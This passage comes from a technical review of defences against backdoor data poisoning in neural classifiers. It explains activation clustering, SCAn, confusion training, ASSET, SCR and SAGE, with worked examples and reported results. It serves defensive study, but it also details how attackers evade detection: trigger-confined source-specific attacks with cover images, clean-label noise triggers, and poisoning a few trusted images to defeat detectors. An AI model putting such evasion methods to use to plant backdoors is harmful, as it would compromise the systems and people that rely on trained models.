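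In exclusionary reclassification, the defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. Let l be the number of examples that the network assigns to their given label, and p the number that it assigns to the most common other class. The defender treats the cluster as poisoned if l/p is below a threshold, which Chen and colleagues recommend setting to 1. If the cluster contains stop signs labelled as speed limits, a network trained without them will mostly classify them as stop signs, so l is small and p is large. The defender also learns which class the attacker took the images from.

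This test requires another training run for each cluster the defender checks. It also relies on the poisoned examples having wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the new network may classify most of the poisoned pictures correctly, so the cluster would pass the test. Chen and colleagues tested only dirty-label attacks.

A test that takes less computation compares cluster sizes. The defender decides in advance what share of a class an attacker could plausibly have poisoned, and flags any cluster smaller than that. The reasoning is that k-means tends to split a clean class into roughly equal halves, but a poisoned class into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one.

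The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For one example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the other cluster. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of the class is the average over all its examples. A score near 1 means two tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that the boundary cuts through a single group. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison. With a trusted set, the defender could instead measure what clean classes normally score.

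### The size test on a class with 150 poisoned images

Suppose a class contains 5,000 clean and 150 poisoned images, so 2.9% of it is poisoned. The defender flags any cluster that contains less than 10% of the class, which is 515 images. If k-means puts all the poisoned images in one cluster and all the clean ones in the other, the defender removes exactly the 150 poisoned images.

However, k-means simply looks for the division that most reduces the total squared distance between the examples and their cluster centres. Separating a group of m images from a group of n, with a distance g between their centres, reduces this total by

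mn/(m + n) × g².

For 150 and 5,000 images, that is about 146g². Suppose the images also vary along another direction, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cutting the class in half along that direction reduces the total by 2σ²/π per image, or about 3,280σ² altogether. This cut therefore gives a lower total than separating the poison unless g is more than about 4.7σ. If g is smaller, k-means produces two clusters of about 2,575 images, each with about half the poison, and the size test flags neither. With 500 poisoned images, g would only have to exceed about 2.8σ. Activation clustering thus has the same difficulty with rare poison as spectral signatures.

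A higher limit makes the test more likely to remove clean images. If k-means splits the same class 70/30 along some natural difference and the limit is 35%, the defender removes about 1,500 images, nearly all of them clean, and most of the poisoned images stay in the dataset.

### Results on digits, traffic signs and film reviews

In the original experiments, Chen and colleagues planted ten backdoors in MNIST at once, so that a trigger in the corner of an image made the model classify each digit as the next one up. Activation clustering separated the poisoned images from the clean ones almost without error, whether 10%, 15% or 33% of each class was poisoned. It was 100% accurate on the LISA traffic signs with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, and on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews with 10% of the negative class poisoned.

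They also tested whether k-means would separate natural subgroups instead of the poison. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, "7+", and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Accuracy was still 99.9%. They then poisoned the class of warning signs, which ranges from pedestrian crossings to road dips, with both stop signs and speed limit signs, and accuracy was 100%.

They attribute this to the network having to learn the differences between classes but not those within a class. The poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s lay close to the clean ones in the representation, while the 7s, 8s and 9s, which shared a label, were much less well separated from one another.

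The next table compares the three tests on poisoned and clean versions of the same classes. Poison made up 15% of most poisoned versions, but 30% of the warning signs and about 10% of the reviews.

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | l/p, poisoned | l/p, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 15.18 |
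| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 | 8.92 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8.35 |
| Digit 3 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.49 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0 | 15.47 |
| Digit 5 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Digits 7+ | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 23.74 |
| Speed limits | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.83 |
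| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 315.5 |

Exclusionary reclassification was the most reliable method. No poisoned cluster scored above 0.13 and no clean one below 3.54, so the threshold of 1 has a wide margin on both sides. Cluster size also separated poisoned from clean classes, but only barely, since the largest poisoned cluster held 29% of its class and the smallest clean one held 30%. No silhouette threshold works for all ten classes. A threshold of 0.10 would raise false alarms on three clean classes, and 0.15 would miss three poisoned ones.

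### Fainter triggers and heavier poison

These experiments used conspicuous triggers and a lot of poisoned data. Guo and colleagues describe work by Xiang and co-authors, who found that k-means often fails to separate the groups when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10. Xiang and co-authors replaced k-means with a Gaussian mixture model in which the number of clusters is set automatically. They then blurred the images, because a network tends to assign a poisoned image to its true class once the changed pixel is gone. This version detected 96.2% to 98.9% of the poisoned images with a false-positive rate of at most 0.4%, but the blurring step is designed for that kind of trigger.

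Heavy poisoning defeats the size test in the opposite way. Tamang tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on the same poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Activation clustering flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class. Its detection rate was 91.6% when 1% of the whole dataset was poisoned and 96.0% at 5%, but zero in all five training runs at 10%. At 5%, poison made up a third of the target class, just under the limit. At 10% it made up half, so even a perfect split would have produced two equal clusters, both too large to flag. Tamang did not check whether k-means had separated the groups at 10%. If it had, exclusionary reclassification, which does not depend on cluster size, might have caught the poison.

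### Triggers that work on only one class

In the attacks described so far, the trigger is meant to work on almost any image. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, argue that such attacks are easy to detect because the trigger dominates the network's representation of the image. They tested this on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes and 39,209 training images. They put a trigger on 200 images from a single class and gave them the target label. The resulting network assigned the target label to 54.6% of triggered images from all classes and to 98.7% of random pictures that contained the trigger but no traffic sign. The network had apparently learned to assign the label based on the trigger, largely regardless of what else was in the picture.

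An attacker can prevent this by making the backdoor *source-specific*, so that the trigger works only on inputs from certain classes. Tang and colleagues call this a targeted contamination attack (TaCT). They give the example of a face-recognition system that mistakes a dishonest system administrator for the chief executive when he wears the trigger, but still recognises anyone else who wears it. The attacker adds two sets of images to the training data. The attack images come from the source class and carry the trigger and the target label. The *cover images* come from other classes and also carry the trigger, but keep their correct labels. To fit both sets, the network must learn to respond to the trigger only when it appears with features of the source class.

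A few cover images are enough to largely confine the trigger's effect to the source class. When attack images made up 2% of the GTSRB training data and cover images 0.1%, the attack succeeded on 97.0% of images from the source class, while the trigger caused misclassification on only 12.1% of images from other classes. With 1% cover images, the figures were 98.0% and 4.7%.

Activation clustering did badly against this attack. Tang and colleagues measured how many clean classes it would wrongly flag if the silhouette score threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the target classes. It would flag none under ordinary attacks, but 77.5% on GTSRB and 21.1% on CIFAR-10 under source-specific attacks. These are percentages of classes, so they are not comparable with the share of clean images that a detector flags. Tang and colleagues do not report results for exclusionary reclassification, the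 test that Chen and colleagues recommended.

The failure is a problem for Chen and colleagues' explanation of why their method works. If poisoned examples stand out because they resemble their source class, they should stand out at least as clearly when the trigger works only on inputs that the network recognises as the source class.

### SCAn's model

Tang and colleagues' answer was SCAn, short for "Statistical Contamination Analyzer". It models the representation r of an image in class t as

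r = μₜ + e,

where μₜ is the average for the class, which they call its identity, and e is variation that follows the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, μₜ would correspond to a particular person, and e to pose, lighting and expression. Since anyone can smile, the way a smile changes the representation should be much the same for everyone. The defender can therefore learn from other classes how much a class ought to vary.

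In a poisoned class, there are two averages instead of one: μ₁ for the clean images and μ₂ for the poisoned ones. Both groups have the same variation around their averages. SCAn works as follows:

1. Record the representations of the trusted set and of all the training images.
2. Estimate S, the covariance matrix of e, from the trusted set. An iterative procedure alternates between splitting each representation into identity and variation and re-estimating how much each part varies.
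3. For each class, estimate the single average μₜ.
4. Divide the class into two groups at random, estimate μ₁ and μ₂, reassign each image to the group that fits it better, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
5. Compare how well one group and two groups fit the class.

Step 4 is close to k-means, except that it uses S to measure differences relative to the normal variation within classes. SPECTRE also rescales the data before looking for poison, but it estimates the scale from the suspect class.

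The comparison in step 5 is a likelihood-ratio test. Write d²(r, μ) = (r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) for the squared distance between r and μ on the new scale. The statistic is

Jₜ = Σ [d²(r, μₜ) − d²(r, μⱼ)],

where the sum covers all images in the class and μⱼ is the average of the group to which the image belongs. Jₜ is twice the logarithm of how much more probable the data are with two groups than with one. Two groups always fit at least as well, so the defender has to know how large Jₜ gets for a clean class.

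Tang and colleagues first standardise it as J̄ₜ = (Jₜ − k)/√(2k), where k is the number of extra parameters in the model with two groups. They then compare the classes with one another:

J*ₜ = |J̄ₜ − m| / (1.4826 × MAD).

Here m is the median of J̄ over all classes, and MAD is the median distance from m. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the data follow a bell curve. SCAn reports a class as contaminated if J* exceeds e² ≈ 7.39. Tang and colleagues say that this gives a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁹, which holds only if the scores of clean classes follow a bell curve. Since k is the same for every class, it cancels out of J*, and the test measures how far a class lies from the typical class.

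Suppose that, in the class of 5,000 clean and 150 poisoned images, the shared variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction after rescaling, and the poison lies 8 units from the clean images. If SCAn separates the groups correctly, J is about 146 × 8², or 9,320, by the same formula as for k-means. Cutting a clean class of 5,000 images in half gives a J of about 3,180. If the MAD of J is 100 (an invented figure), the poisoned class has a J* of about 41 and SCAn flags it. At a distance of 5 units, J would be 3,640 and J* about 3, so SCAn would not flag the class.

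The test compares classes, so it needs several, most of them clean. With two classes, both lie equally far from the median, so J* is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, and SCAn could never flag either. It would not work on the film-review classifier, for instance. In their one experiment with two classes, dogs and fish, Tang and colleagues compared the unstandardised values of J instead.

### How well SCAn works and how much trusted data it needs

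Tang and colleagues tested SCAn against source-specific attacks on traffic signs, faces and ImageNet, a set of photographs in about a thousand classes. With a trusted set equal to 10% of the dataset, the target class's J* was orders of magnitude higher than those of the clean classes. In the comparison with activation clustering, SCAn used 1,000 trusted images. With the threshold set to catch 99.5% of the target classes, it wrongly flagged 0.19% of the clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10.

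SCAn apparently needs much less trusted data against a single backdoor. A trusted set of 0.3% of the dataset was enough, or about 120 images for a dataset the size of GTSRB. SCAn still worked when the attacker had contaminated 17% of each class in the trusted set.

SCAn has more trouble detecting several backdoors with different target classes, because they raise the typical value of J against which it compares each class. With 1% trusted data, SCAn began to miss target classes once there were eight triggers. To detect attacks on 21 of GTSRB's 43 classes, it needed trusted data equal to 18% of the dataset, or about 7,000 verified images. The comparison no longer works when more than half the classes are targets, but such an attack is also easier to notice. On ImageNet, such an attack lowered the network's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

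Other researchers have had much less success with SCAn. Yang and colleagues gave it 30 trusted images per class and tested it against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. It failed to identify the poisoned class in seven of them, including a simple patch trigger with 1% of the dataset poisoned. It also failed in three of nine attacks on CIFAR-100 and three of nine on Tiny ImageNet. When it did identify the class, it caught between 90% and 100% of the poisoned images, and its false positive rate was zero to two decimal places.

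SCAn's failures on all three datasets included source-specific attacks, which Tang and colleagues designed it to detect. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used the same proportions of attack and cover images as Tang and colleagues (2% and 3%). The results may differ because Yang and colleagues used a ResNet, while Tang and colleagues used a smaller network. The trusted set may also have been too small, since the network's late layers produce at least 512 numbers per image and 300 trusted images cannot determine the variation in every direction. But this would not explain why 0.3% of the data was enough in the original paper.

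Yang and colleagues' comparison also casts doubt on Tang and colleagues' claim that source-specific poison blends in with the clean images. Given the target class and the amount of poison, SPECTRE found between 85.2% and 91.8% of the poisoned images on the three datasets. Tang and colleagues based part of their claim on plots of the two directions of greatest variance, where poisoned and clean images overlapped. The failures of spectral signatures show that poisoned images can overlap with clean ones in those directions and still be separate in others.

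### Honest data with small subgroups

Every method in this section treats a small, distinct group within a class as suspicious, but unpoisoned data contain such groups too. Suppose the 150 unusual images in the example were photographs of speed-limit signs taken at night. K-means could separate them from the daytime photographs just as cleanly, and the size test would remove them. The network would be retrained without any night-time examples.

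In practice, clean data can trigger these tests. In two of Tamang's five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, activation clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, or 3.5% and 3.0% of the dataset. It flagged none in the other three, although only the random seed differed. Tamang doesn't explain the difference, but k-means probably split one class about 65/35 in one run and 70/30 in the other. Each class has 5,000 images, so the smaller cluster would have fallen below the 35% limit of 1,750 and counted as suspicious. The clean 4s and the merged digits in Chen and colleagues' experiments also split 70/30, so a 35% limit would have flagged them too.

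Exclusionary reclassification gives a clean subgroup a better chance of passing, because a new network may still recognise the images that the defender left out. But the more unusual the subgroup, the less the network can learn about it from the rest of the class. When Chen and colleagues left out one of the two clusters of clean 5s, the new network recognised only 57% of the images in that cluster. The cluster still passed because the errors were scattered over several other digits. A clean subgroup that mostly resembled one other class could be wrongly flagged as poisoned.

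The risk for SCAn is its assumption that all classes vary in the same way. In a face dataset, Tang and colleagues found that classes containing both baby and adult photographs of a person had a higher J* than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones. The assumption is plausible for faces and traffic signs, but less so for a dataset with classes as different as frogs and trucks. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, SCAn's problem was missed poison rather than false alarms.

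Combining data from several honest sources can create subgroups too. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that compares examples on six features. On clean data from a single source, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples. On an equal mixture of clean sources, it removed 20%, with very uneven losses across the sources. It removed 5% of the examples from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, when CC3M was filtered alone, but 41% when CC3M was part of the mixture. The filter works differently from activation clustering, but a developer who combines several sources before clustering should expect a similar problem.

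Even a clean dataset can produce a model with a working trigger. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 "natural backdoors" in 56 models that nobody had poisoned. In one model, a patch covering about 1% of the picture made the model assign 94% of ImageNet's validation images to a single class. They attribute these backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. A developer who finds a working trigger in a model therefore cannot conclude that the dataset contains poisoned examples.

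A person can often tell whether a flagged cluster is poisoned by looking at it. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the reviewer a mosaic of the cluster's images or their average. For the speed-limit class, the mosaic showed stop signs with notes on them, which were clearly not a legitimate subgroup. For text, they listed the most characteristic words of each cluster. In the negative film reviews, the smaller cluster contained 479 reviews, and its list included "good", "fun" and the trigger. A clean-label attack with a faint trigger would be much harder to recognise this way, since the reviewer would see ordinary pictures with correct labels.

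## Detectors that alter training or compare with trusted examples

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering and SCAn all need the poisoned examples to separate from the clean ones in an ordinarily trained network. Qi and colleagues argue that the defender can actively encourage this separation. The attacker cannot interfere after handing over the dataset, but the defender can still alter the data, choose the network and change how it trains. The defender discards the detection network afterwards, so it does not have to be accurate as long as it responds differently to poisoned and clean examples.

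They also make the argument formally. With an ordinary detector, the defender chooses only the decision rule, seeking the highest detection rate within a limit on the false-positive rate. Their defender also chooses the training algorithm. The best achievable result is at least as good, since the defender can always choose ordinary training. This does not show that any particular change to training helps, so the case for changing training depends on experiments.

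### How confusion training works

Qi and colleagues' own method, confusion training, tries to make a network lose its ability to recognise ordinary images while it keeps responding to the trigger. It needs a trusted set, by default 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, and has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset in the usual way.
2. Draw a random batch of suspect images with their given labels, and a random batch of trusted images. Give each trusted image a random wrong label.
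3. Adjust the network slightly to fit both batches, with much more weight on the trusted one. Repeat steps 2 and 3 6,000 times, choosing new wrong labels each time.
4. Rank all the suspect images by how well the network predicts their given labels. Keep the best-predicted half and return to step 1 with only those images. The next rounds keep 20%, 4%, 2% and 1% of the dataset.
5. After the sixth round, flag each image to which the network still assigns its given label, but only in classes whose representations clearly form two groups.

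The quantity that step 3 reduces is

L = [ℓ(suspect batch, given labels) + (λ − 1) × ℓ(trusted batch, random wrong labels)] / λ.

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the label it is supposed to predict. Qi and colleagues set λ to 20, so the trusted batch has 95% of the weight.

If the network cannot tell suspect pictures of frogs in CIFAR-10 from trusted ones, the label "frog" has 5% of the weight across those pictures, and each of the nine wrong labels has 10.6%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these shares, so the network learns to give "frog" a lower probability than any other label. The detector therefore does not flag a clean picture of a frog.

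An attacker might add the trigger to an image of a truck and label it "frog". The trusted images contain no triggers, so their random labels never contradict the link between the trigger and "frog". The network can still reduce its loss by using that link, and it keeps classifying the truck as a frog. The detector flags the image because the prediction matches the given label.

The wrong labels have to change constantly, because the network could memorise fixed ones for every image in both batches, and the detector would then flag the whole dataset. The trusted images don't need labels, because the network from step 1 predicts them accurately enough for the defender to know which label to avoid.

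The frog calculation does not apply to datasets with many classes. In GTSRB, with 43 classes, the 95% is spread over 42 wrong labels at about 2.3% each, so the true label, at 5%, would still be the most likely. Confusion training still works on GTSRB, probably because the changing labels disrupt the network long before it learns these probabilities. The later rounds also contain few clean images to learn from. Qi and colleagues prove that the method works for a linear model with two classes, but say this does not guarantee that it works for deep networks.

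### Results of confusion training

Qi and colleagues ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on GTSRB, not counting two designed to blend poisoned and clean representations. Six of the nine CIFAR-10 attacks each poisoned only 0.3% of the dataset, or 150 images. Activation clustering found none of the poisoned images in four of these six attacks, as one would expect when k-means has to find such a small group. Confusion training found at least 99.8% of the poisoned images in all six.

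Across all 16 attacks, confusion training detected at least 96.5% of the poison, had a false-positive rate of at most 2.4%, and kept attack success after retraining at or below 3.7%. SPECTRE did nearly as well on CIFAR-10, where it found at least 88.7% of the poison in each attack, but on GTSRB it found none in two of the seven attacks. Like the earlier detectors, confusion training removes some images even when there is no poison (2.2% of CIFAR-10 and 3.3% of GTSRB).

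Qi and colleagues also tested confusion training on much larger datasets. On ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, with 1% poisoned, it used 5,000 trusted images and found at least 99.5% of the poison in three attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They then trained a network with more than ten times as many parameters on the cleaned data. It reached about 80.7% accuracy, and the attacks never succeeded. On Ember, a collection of features from 600,000 Windows programs for training malware detectors, confusion training found at least 99.8% of the poison in two attacks, with false-positive rates of 3%.

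These results depend on the choice of network and the size of the trusted set. The method gave stable results with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121. Qi and colleagues think it needs a network that is easy to train. With 250 trusted images instead of 2,000, detection of the ordinary attacks barely changed, but the false-positive rate rose to between 2% and 19%, and the method removed 12.5% of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Accuracy after retraining stayed above 91%.

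### How ASSET works

Confusion training needs labels on the suspect data, but many developers first train on unlabelled images. *ASSET* ("Active Separation via Offset"; Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) presents a detection method that doesn't need labels. The method trains a detector network towards two opposed goals.

For each image, the network computes one raw score per class. Write f₁ to f_k for these scores and f̄ for their average. The variance

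V = (1/k) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

is close to zero when the network has no preference among the classes. ASSET changes the network so that V falls on a batch of trusted images, then changes it again so that V rises on a batch of suspect images, and keeps alternating. The clean suspect images resemble the trusted ones, so lowering V on the trusted images largely cancels the rise. Nothing cancels it for the poisoned images, so they end up with a high V. If the suspect data has labels, ASSET raises the cross-entropy loss of the given labels instead of V, because this separates the groups faster.

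This simple version fails when poison is rare, since most batches then contain little or none. It also fails when the network needs long training to learn the backdoor, because the detector starts to memorise individual images and gives even the clean suspects a high loss. Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner loop that picks out the likely poison in each suspect batch. A small network is trained on the outputs of an ordinarily trained, backdoored model to label trusted images 0 and suspect ones 1. Clean images appear with both labels, so the small network gives them intermediate scores, but poisoned images appear only with the label 1. ASSET then raises the loss only on the images with scores exceptionally close to 1.

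On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 images carrying a small patch, the inner loop raised ASSET's detection rate from 39.0% to 99.5%. However, the loop means that ASSET still relies partly on ordinary training, which Qi and colleagues wanted to avoid.

To set the threshold, ASSET puts aside the half of the dataset with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the rest, and flags every image whose loss would be extremely improbable under that curve. The defender does not have to estimate how much of the dataset is poisoned, but must assume that it is no more than half. Pan and colleagues rejected the more obvious method of fitting one curve to clean images and another to poisoned ones because, when poison is rare, both curves tend to fit the clean images.

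### ASSET with labelled data

Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven other detectors against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, giving every detector that uses trusted data the same 1,000 trusted images. On average, ASSET found 95.8% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean ones. It did worst against an attack that warps images, finding 90.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagging 8.1% of the clean ones.

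Confusion training's average detection rate of 83.5% is misleading because it combines 0% on one attack with at least 95.2% on each of the other six. On those six, it averaged 97.5%, compared with 96.4% for ASSET, so ASSET's higher overall average comes from a single attack.

Narcissus is a clean-label attack that adds faint noise to 25 pictures of the target class, or 0.05% of the dataset. The attacker optimises the noise so that the network responds to it as it would to a natural feature of the class. According to Pan and colleagues, confusion training fails for this reason, because the random labels that disrupt the features of the target class also disrupt the trigger. ASSET found 23 of the 25 poisoned pictures (92%), and attack success fell from 99.7% to 9.7%. The other six detectors found between 0% and 12%.

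A detection rate close to 100% did not always stop an attack. Confusion training detected 98.1% of 2,500 images with a blended pattern, but the attack still succeeded 31.3% of the time after retraining. Pan and colleagues found that about 30 remaining poisoned images could give an attack a success rate above 30%.

ASSET also worked better under heavy poisoning. Pan and colleagues ran two simple attacks with 25 to 25,000 poisoned images, and ASSET never missed more than 17 poisoned images. Confusion training missed at most two when there were 25, but all of them when there were 25,000. Pan and colleagues suspect that confusion training's settings suit only low poisoning rates. None of these attacks was aimed at ASSET, and detection can drop sharply when the attacker knows exactly how the detector works.

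Planting several backdoors at once affected ASSET and confusion training less than it affected the older methods. With four attacks on four different target classes, ASSET found at least 86.8% of each attack's poisoned examples and confusion training found at least 81.8%. SPECTRE found almost none of the poisoned examples from one of the four attacks.

### Self-supervised and transfer learning

In self-supervised learning, the developer first trains a network on unlabelled images, for instance by teaching it to match two altered versions of the same photograph, and then trains the last layer on a much smaller labelled dataset. An attacker who poisons the unlabelled images can plant a backdoor without changing any labels. The defender can't compare images within a class, because the images have no labels.

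Pan and colleagues tested ASSET against three such attacks on CIFAR-10. Its detection rate averaged 95.0% and was never below 91.5%, with false-positive rates below 0.7%. The best of five older detectors, which they adapted to unlabelled data, averaged 25.7%. Two of the three attacks had success rates below 10%, though, so failing to detect them would have done little harm. The third attack, which hides its trigger in the colour frequencies of the image, succeeded 81.4% of the time. ASSET found 97.4% of its poisoned images and reduced its success rate to 2.5%. On a larger dataset of about 128,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, ASSET's lowest detection rate across four training methods and the same three attacks was 88.6%.

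In transfer learning, the developer takes a network that someone else has trained and continues training it on new data. Pan and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet and continued training it on CIFAR-10 data that they had poisoned. Over four attacks, ASSET averaged 97.2%, with a worst case of 95.2%, while SPECTRE averaged 70.4% and confusion training 63.8%. Confusion training flagged nothing in one attack that poisoned 20% of the CIFAR-10 images, where only the last layer was trainable. Their plots show poisoned and clean images overlapping much more in these networks than in networks trained from scratch, which they attribute to what the network had already learned from ImageNet.

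Confusion training did much better when Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment with STL-10, another set of photographs. It averaged 94.0%, compared with 96.8% for ASSET, although one of the four attacks still succeeded 90.2% of the time after retraining. The large gap on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects particular combinations of attack and dataset more than transfer learning in general. Pan and colleagues ran confusion training themselves, with half as many trusted images as Qi and colleagues normally use.

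### SCR: subtracting what clean images explain

Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (SCR), which Yang and colleagues published in 2026, uses ordinary training. It removes from each representation everything that trusted images of the same class can account for, then looks for a pattern in what is left.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the representations of all suspect and trusted images.
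2. For each suspect image, find the mixture of trusted representations with the same label that comes closest to its own representation h. The weights αⱼ must be zero or positive, add up to one, and minimise ‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖².
3. Subtract this mixture from h to get the residual r.
4. For each class, fit a model in which most residuals scatter around zero and the rest scatter around a common shift u.
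5. Compare the length of u across classes and select the classes in which it is far above the median.
6. In the selected classes, flag the images whose residuals extend unusually far in the direction of u.

The term λ‖α‖² spreads the weight over several trusted images. For an example without this term, suppose a class has trusted representations at (0, 0) and (4, 0). A clean image at (3, 0) is an exact mixture of the two, so its residual is zero. Poisoned images at (1, 2) and (3, 2) differ, but their closest mixtures are (1, 0) and (3, 0), so both have the residual (0, 2). An unusual clean image can also have a large residual, but normally in a direction that other images' residuals don't share.

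SCR also uses the trusted images to set the threshold for step 6. It reconstructs each of them from the others in its class and measures how far the residuals extend along u. With 30 trusted images, it flags suspect images that lie more than about 2.5 standard deviations above the trusted images' average, a cut-off meant to flag about 1% of the clean images in a selected class.

Yang and colleagues tested SCR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On each dataset, its detection rate averaged over the attacks was above 99.5% and its false-positive rate was below 2%. Given these averages, no attack can have had a mean detection rate below 94% on CIFAR-10, which had 12 attacks, or below 95.5% on the other two datasets, which had nine each. Clean accuracy after retraining was within 0.3 percentage points of what a defender would get by removing exactly the poisoned images.

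SCR had a higher average detection rate than each of the eight detectors Yang and colleagues compared it with, including confusion training, SCAn and SPECTRE. However, the conditions suited SCR. Every detector that uses trusted data got 30 images per class, or 300 in total for CIFAR-10, while confusion training normally uses 2,000. The comparison also covers only attacks with a success rate above 80%, typically with 1% or 5% of the data poisoned.

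SCR assumes that the attacker has a single target class. Like SCAn, it compares each class with the median class, so it would probably struggle with attacks on many classes at once. Small clean subgroups could also still cause false alarms. If a class of 5,150 speed-limit sign photos includes 150 taken at night, a random sample of 30 trusted photos has a 41% chance of containing none of the night-time ones. The night-time photos could then share a residual that none of the trusted photos explains, just as poisoned images would.

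### SAGE: using known poison

A trusted set contains only clean examples, so the detector has to treat any departure from them as suspicious. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has also confirmed a few examples as poisoned, perhaps while investigating an incident. The detector can then look for images that resemble the poisoned ones.

A few dozen verified examples are too few to train a classifier, which would simply memorise them. SAGE therefore learns to compare images on a different dataset, CIFAR-100. In each training step, it splits a batch into reference images with known labels and query images, and predicts the label of each query as a weighted average of the reference labels:

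ŷᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) yⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ).

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the representations of images i and j, and τ is a learned parameter that controls how much the closest references outweigh the others. Training moves images with the same label closer together. SAGE then searches the suspect dataset with the same network and formula, but uses the verified examples as references, with yⱼ equal to 1 for poison and 0 for clean images.

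Suppose τ is 10 and a suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to one verified poisoned image and 0.6 to each of ten verified clean ones. Its score is e⁹/(e⁹ + 10e⁶), or about 0.67, so the single poisoned example outweighs all ten clean ones. SAGE never trains on the suspect data, so it also does not depend on a network having learned the backdoor.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on clean-label attacks. Three of the seven attacks tried to make the model misclassify one particular test image without a trigger, so they were not backdoors. In these, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and removed less than 2% of the training data. If the search covered all 50,000 images, SAGE removed at most about 1% of the clean ones. Attack success fell to 5% or less.

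The other four attacks, Narcissus and three versions of a second attack, were backdoors. Han and colleagues say that SAGE was the only defence to suppress them without removing too much data. One competing method achieved a significantly lower attack success rate but removed so many images that the retrained model's accuracy fell below 50%.

SAGE needs verified poisoned examples, which limits where it is useful. A developer who has already found a few poisoned images can use it to look for the rest. But there are no such examples when the question is whether an unfamiliar dataset contains any poison, and examples from another attack may look quite different.

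### What each detector needs

| Detector | Trusted data | Training for detection | Main assumption | Largest dataset tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, 5,000 for ImageNet; no labels | Six rounds, at least twice the cost of ordinary training | The network can still learn the trigger when ordinary features no longer predict the label | ImageNet, 1.3 million images |
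| ASSET | 1,000 images; no labels | Ordinary training, then about the same again | Trusted images resemble the clean suspect ones, and at most half the data is poisoned | 100 ImageNet classes, about 128,000 images |
| SCR | 30 labelled images per class | Ordinary training only | Poisoned images in a single target class share a shift that clean images cannot explain | Tiny ImageNet, 100,000 images |
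| SAGE | A few dozen verified examples, both clean and poisoned | One network, trained on a separate dataset | The remaining poison resembles the verified poison | Tiny ImageNet, 100,000 images |

The running time of confusion training is uncertain. Qi and colleagues measured 150 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 77 for spectral signatures. Pan and colleagues measured 105 minutes, compared with 30 for ordinary training and 60 for ASSET.

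### How good the trusted set has to be

Confusion training used 5,000 trusted images for the thousand classes of ImageNet, or five per class. SCR, at 30 per class, would need 30,000 correctly labeled images. ASSET seems to need far fewer, since ten trusted images were enough to find 98.2% of the poison in one attack on CIFAR-10 and all of it in another. But both were simple dirty-label attacks, and ASSET might need more images to detect a harder one.

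Most of the effort goes into making sure the images are clean, and people are bad at spotting clean-label poison. Han and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and co-authors in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were left unchanged, which is close to chance. Defenders would do better to use images from a source they trust than to inspect images from an unknown source.

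A few poisoned images in ASSET's trusted set of 1,000 can defeat it. Pan and colleagues tested this with 2,500 images that had a patch. The detection rate was 99.5% with a clean trusted set, 85.4% with one poisoned image in the set, 78.7% with five, and 0.16% with ten. Even one would probably have defeated the defence, since a detection rate of 85.4% leaves about 365 poisoned images in the data. ASSET is so sensitive because it lowers the loss on everything in the trusted set, including images with the trigger, which cancels the signal it relies on.

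Other detectors have the same weakness. According to Han and colleagues, Zeng and co-authors found that five defences with trusted sets failed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of them worse than random guessing. In confusion training, a trusted image with the trigger would get random labels, which would weaken the link between trigger and target class. In SCR, a poisoned image among the target class's trusted images could help reconstruct the other poisoned images and shrink their residuals. The exception is SCAn, which tolerated 17% contamination, probably because a few odd images barely change its estimate of how much a class normally varies.

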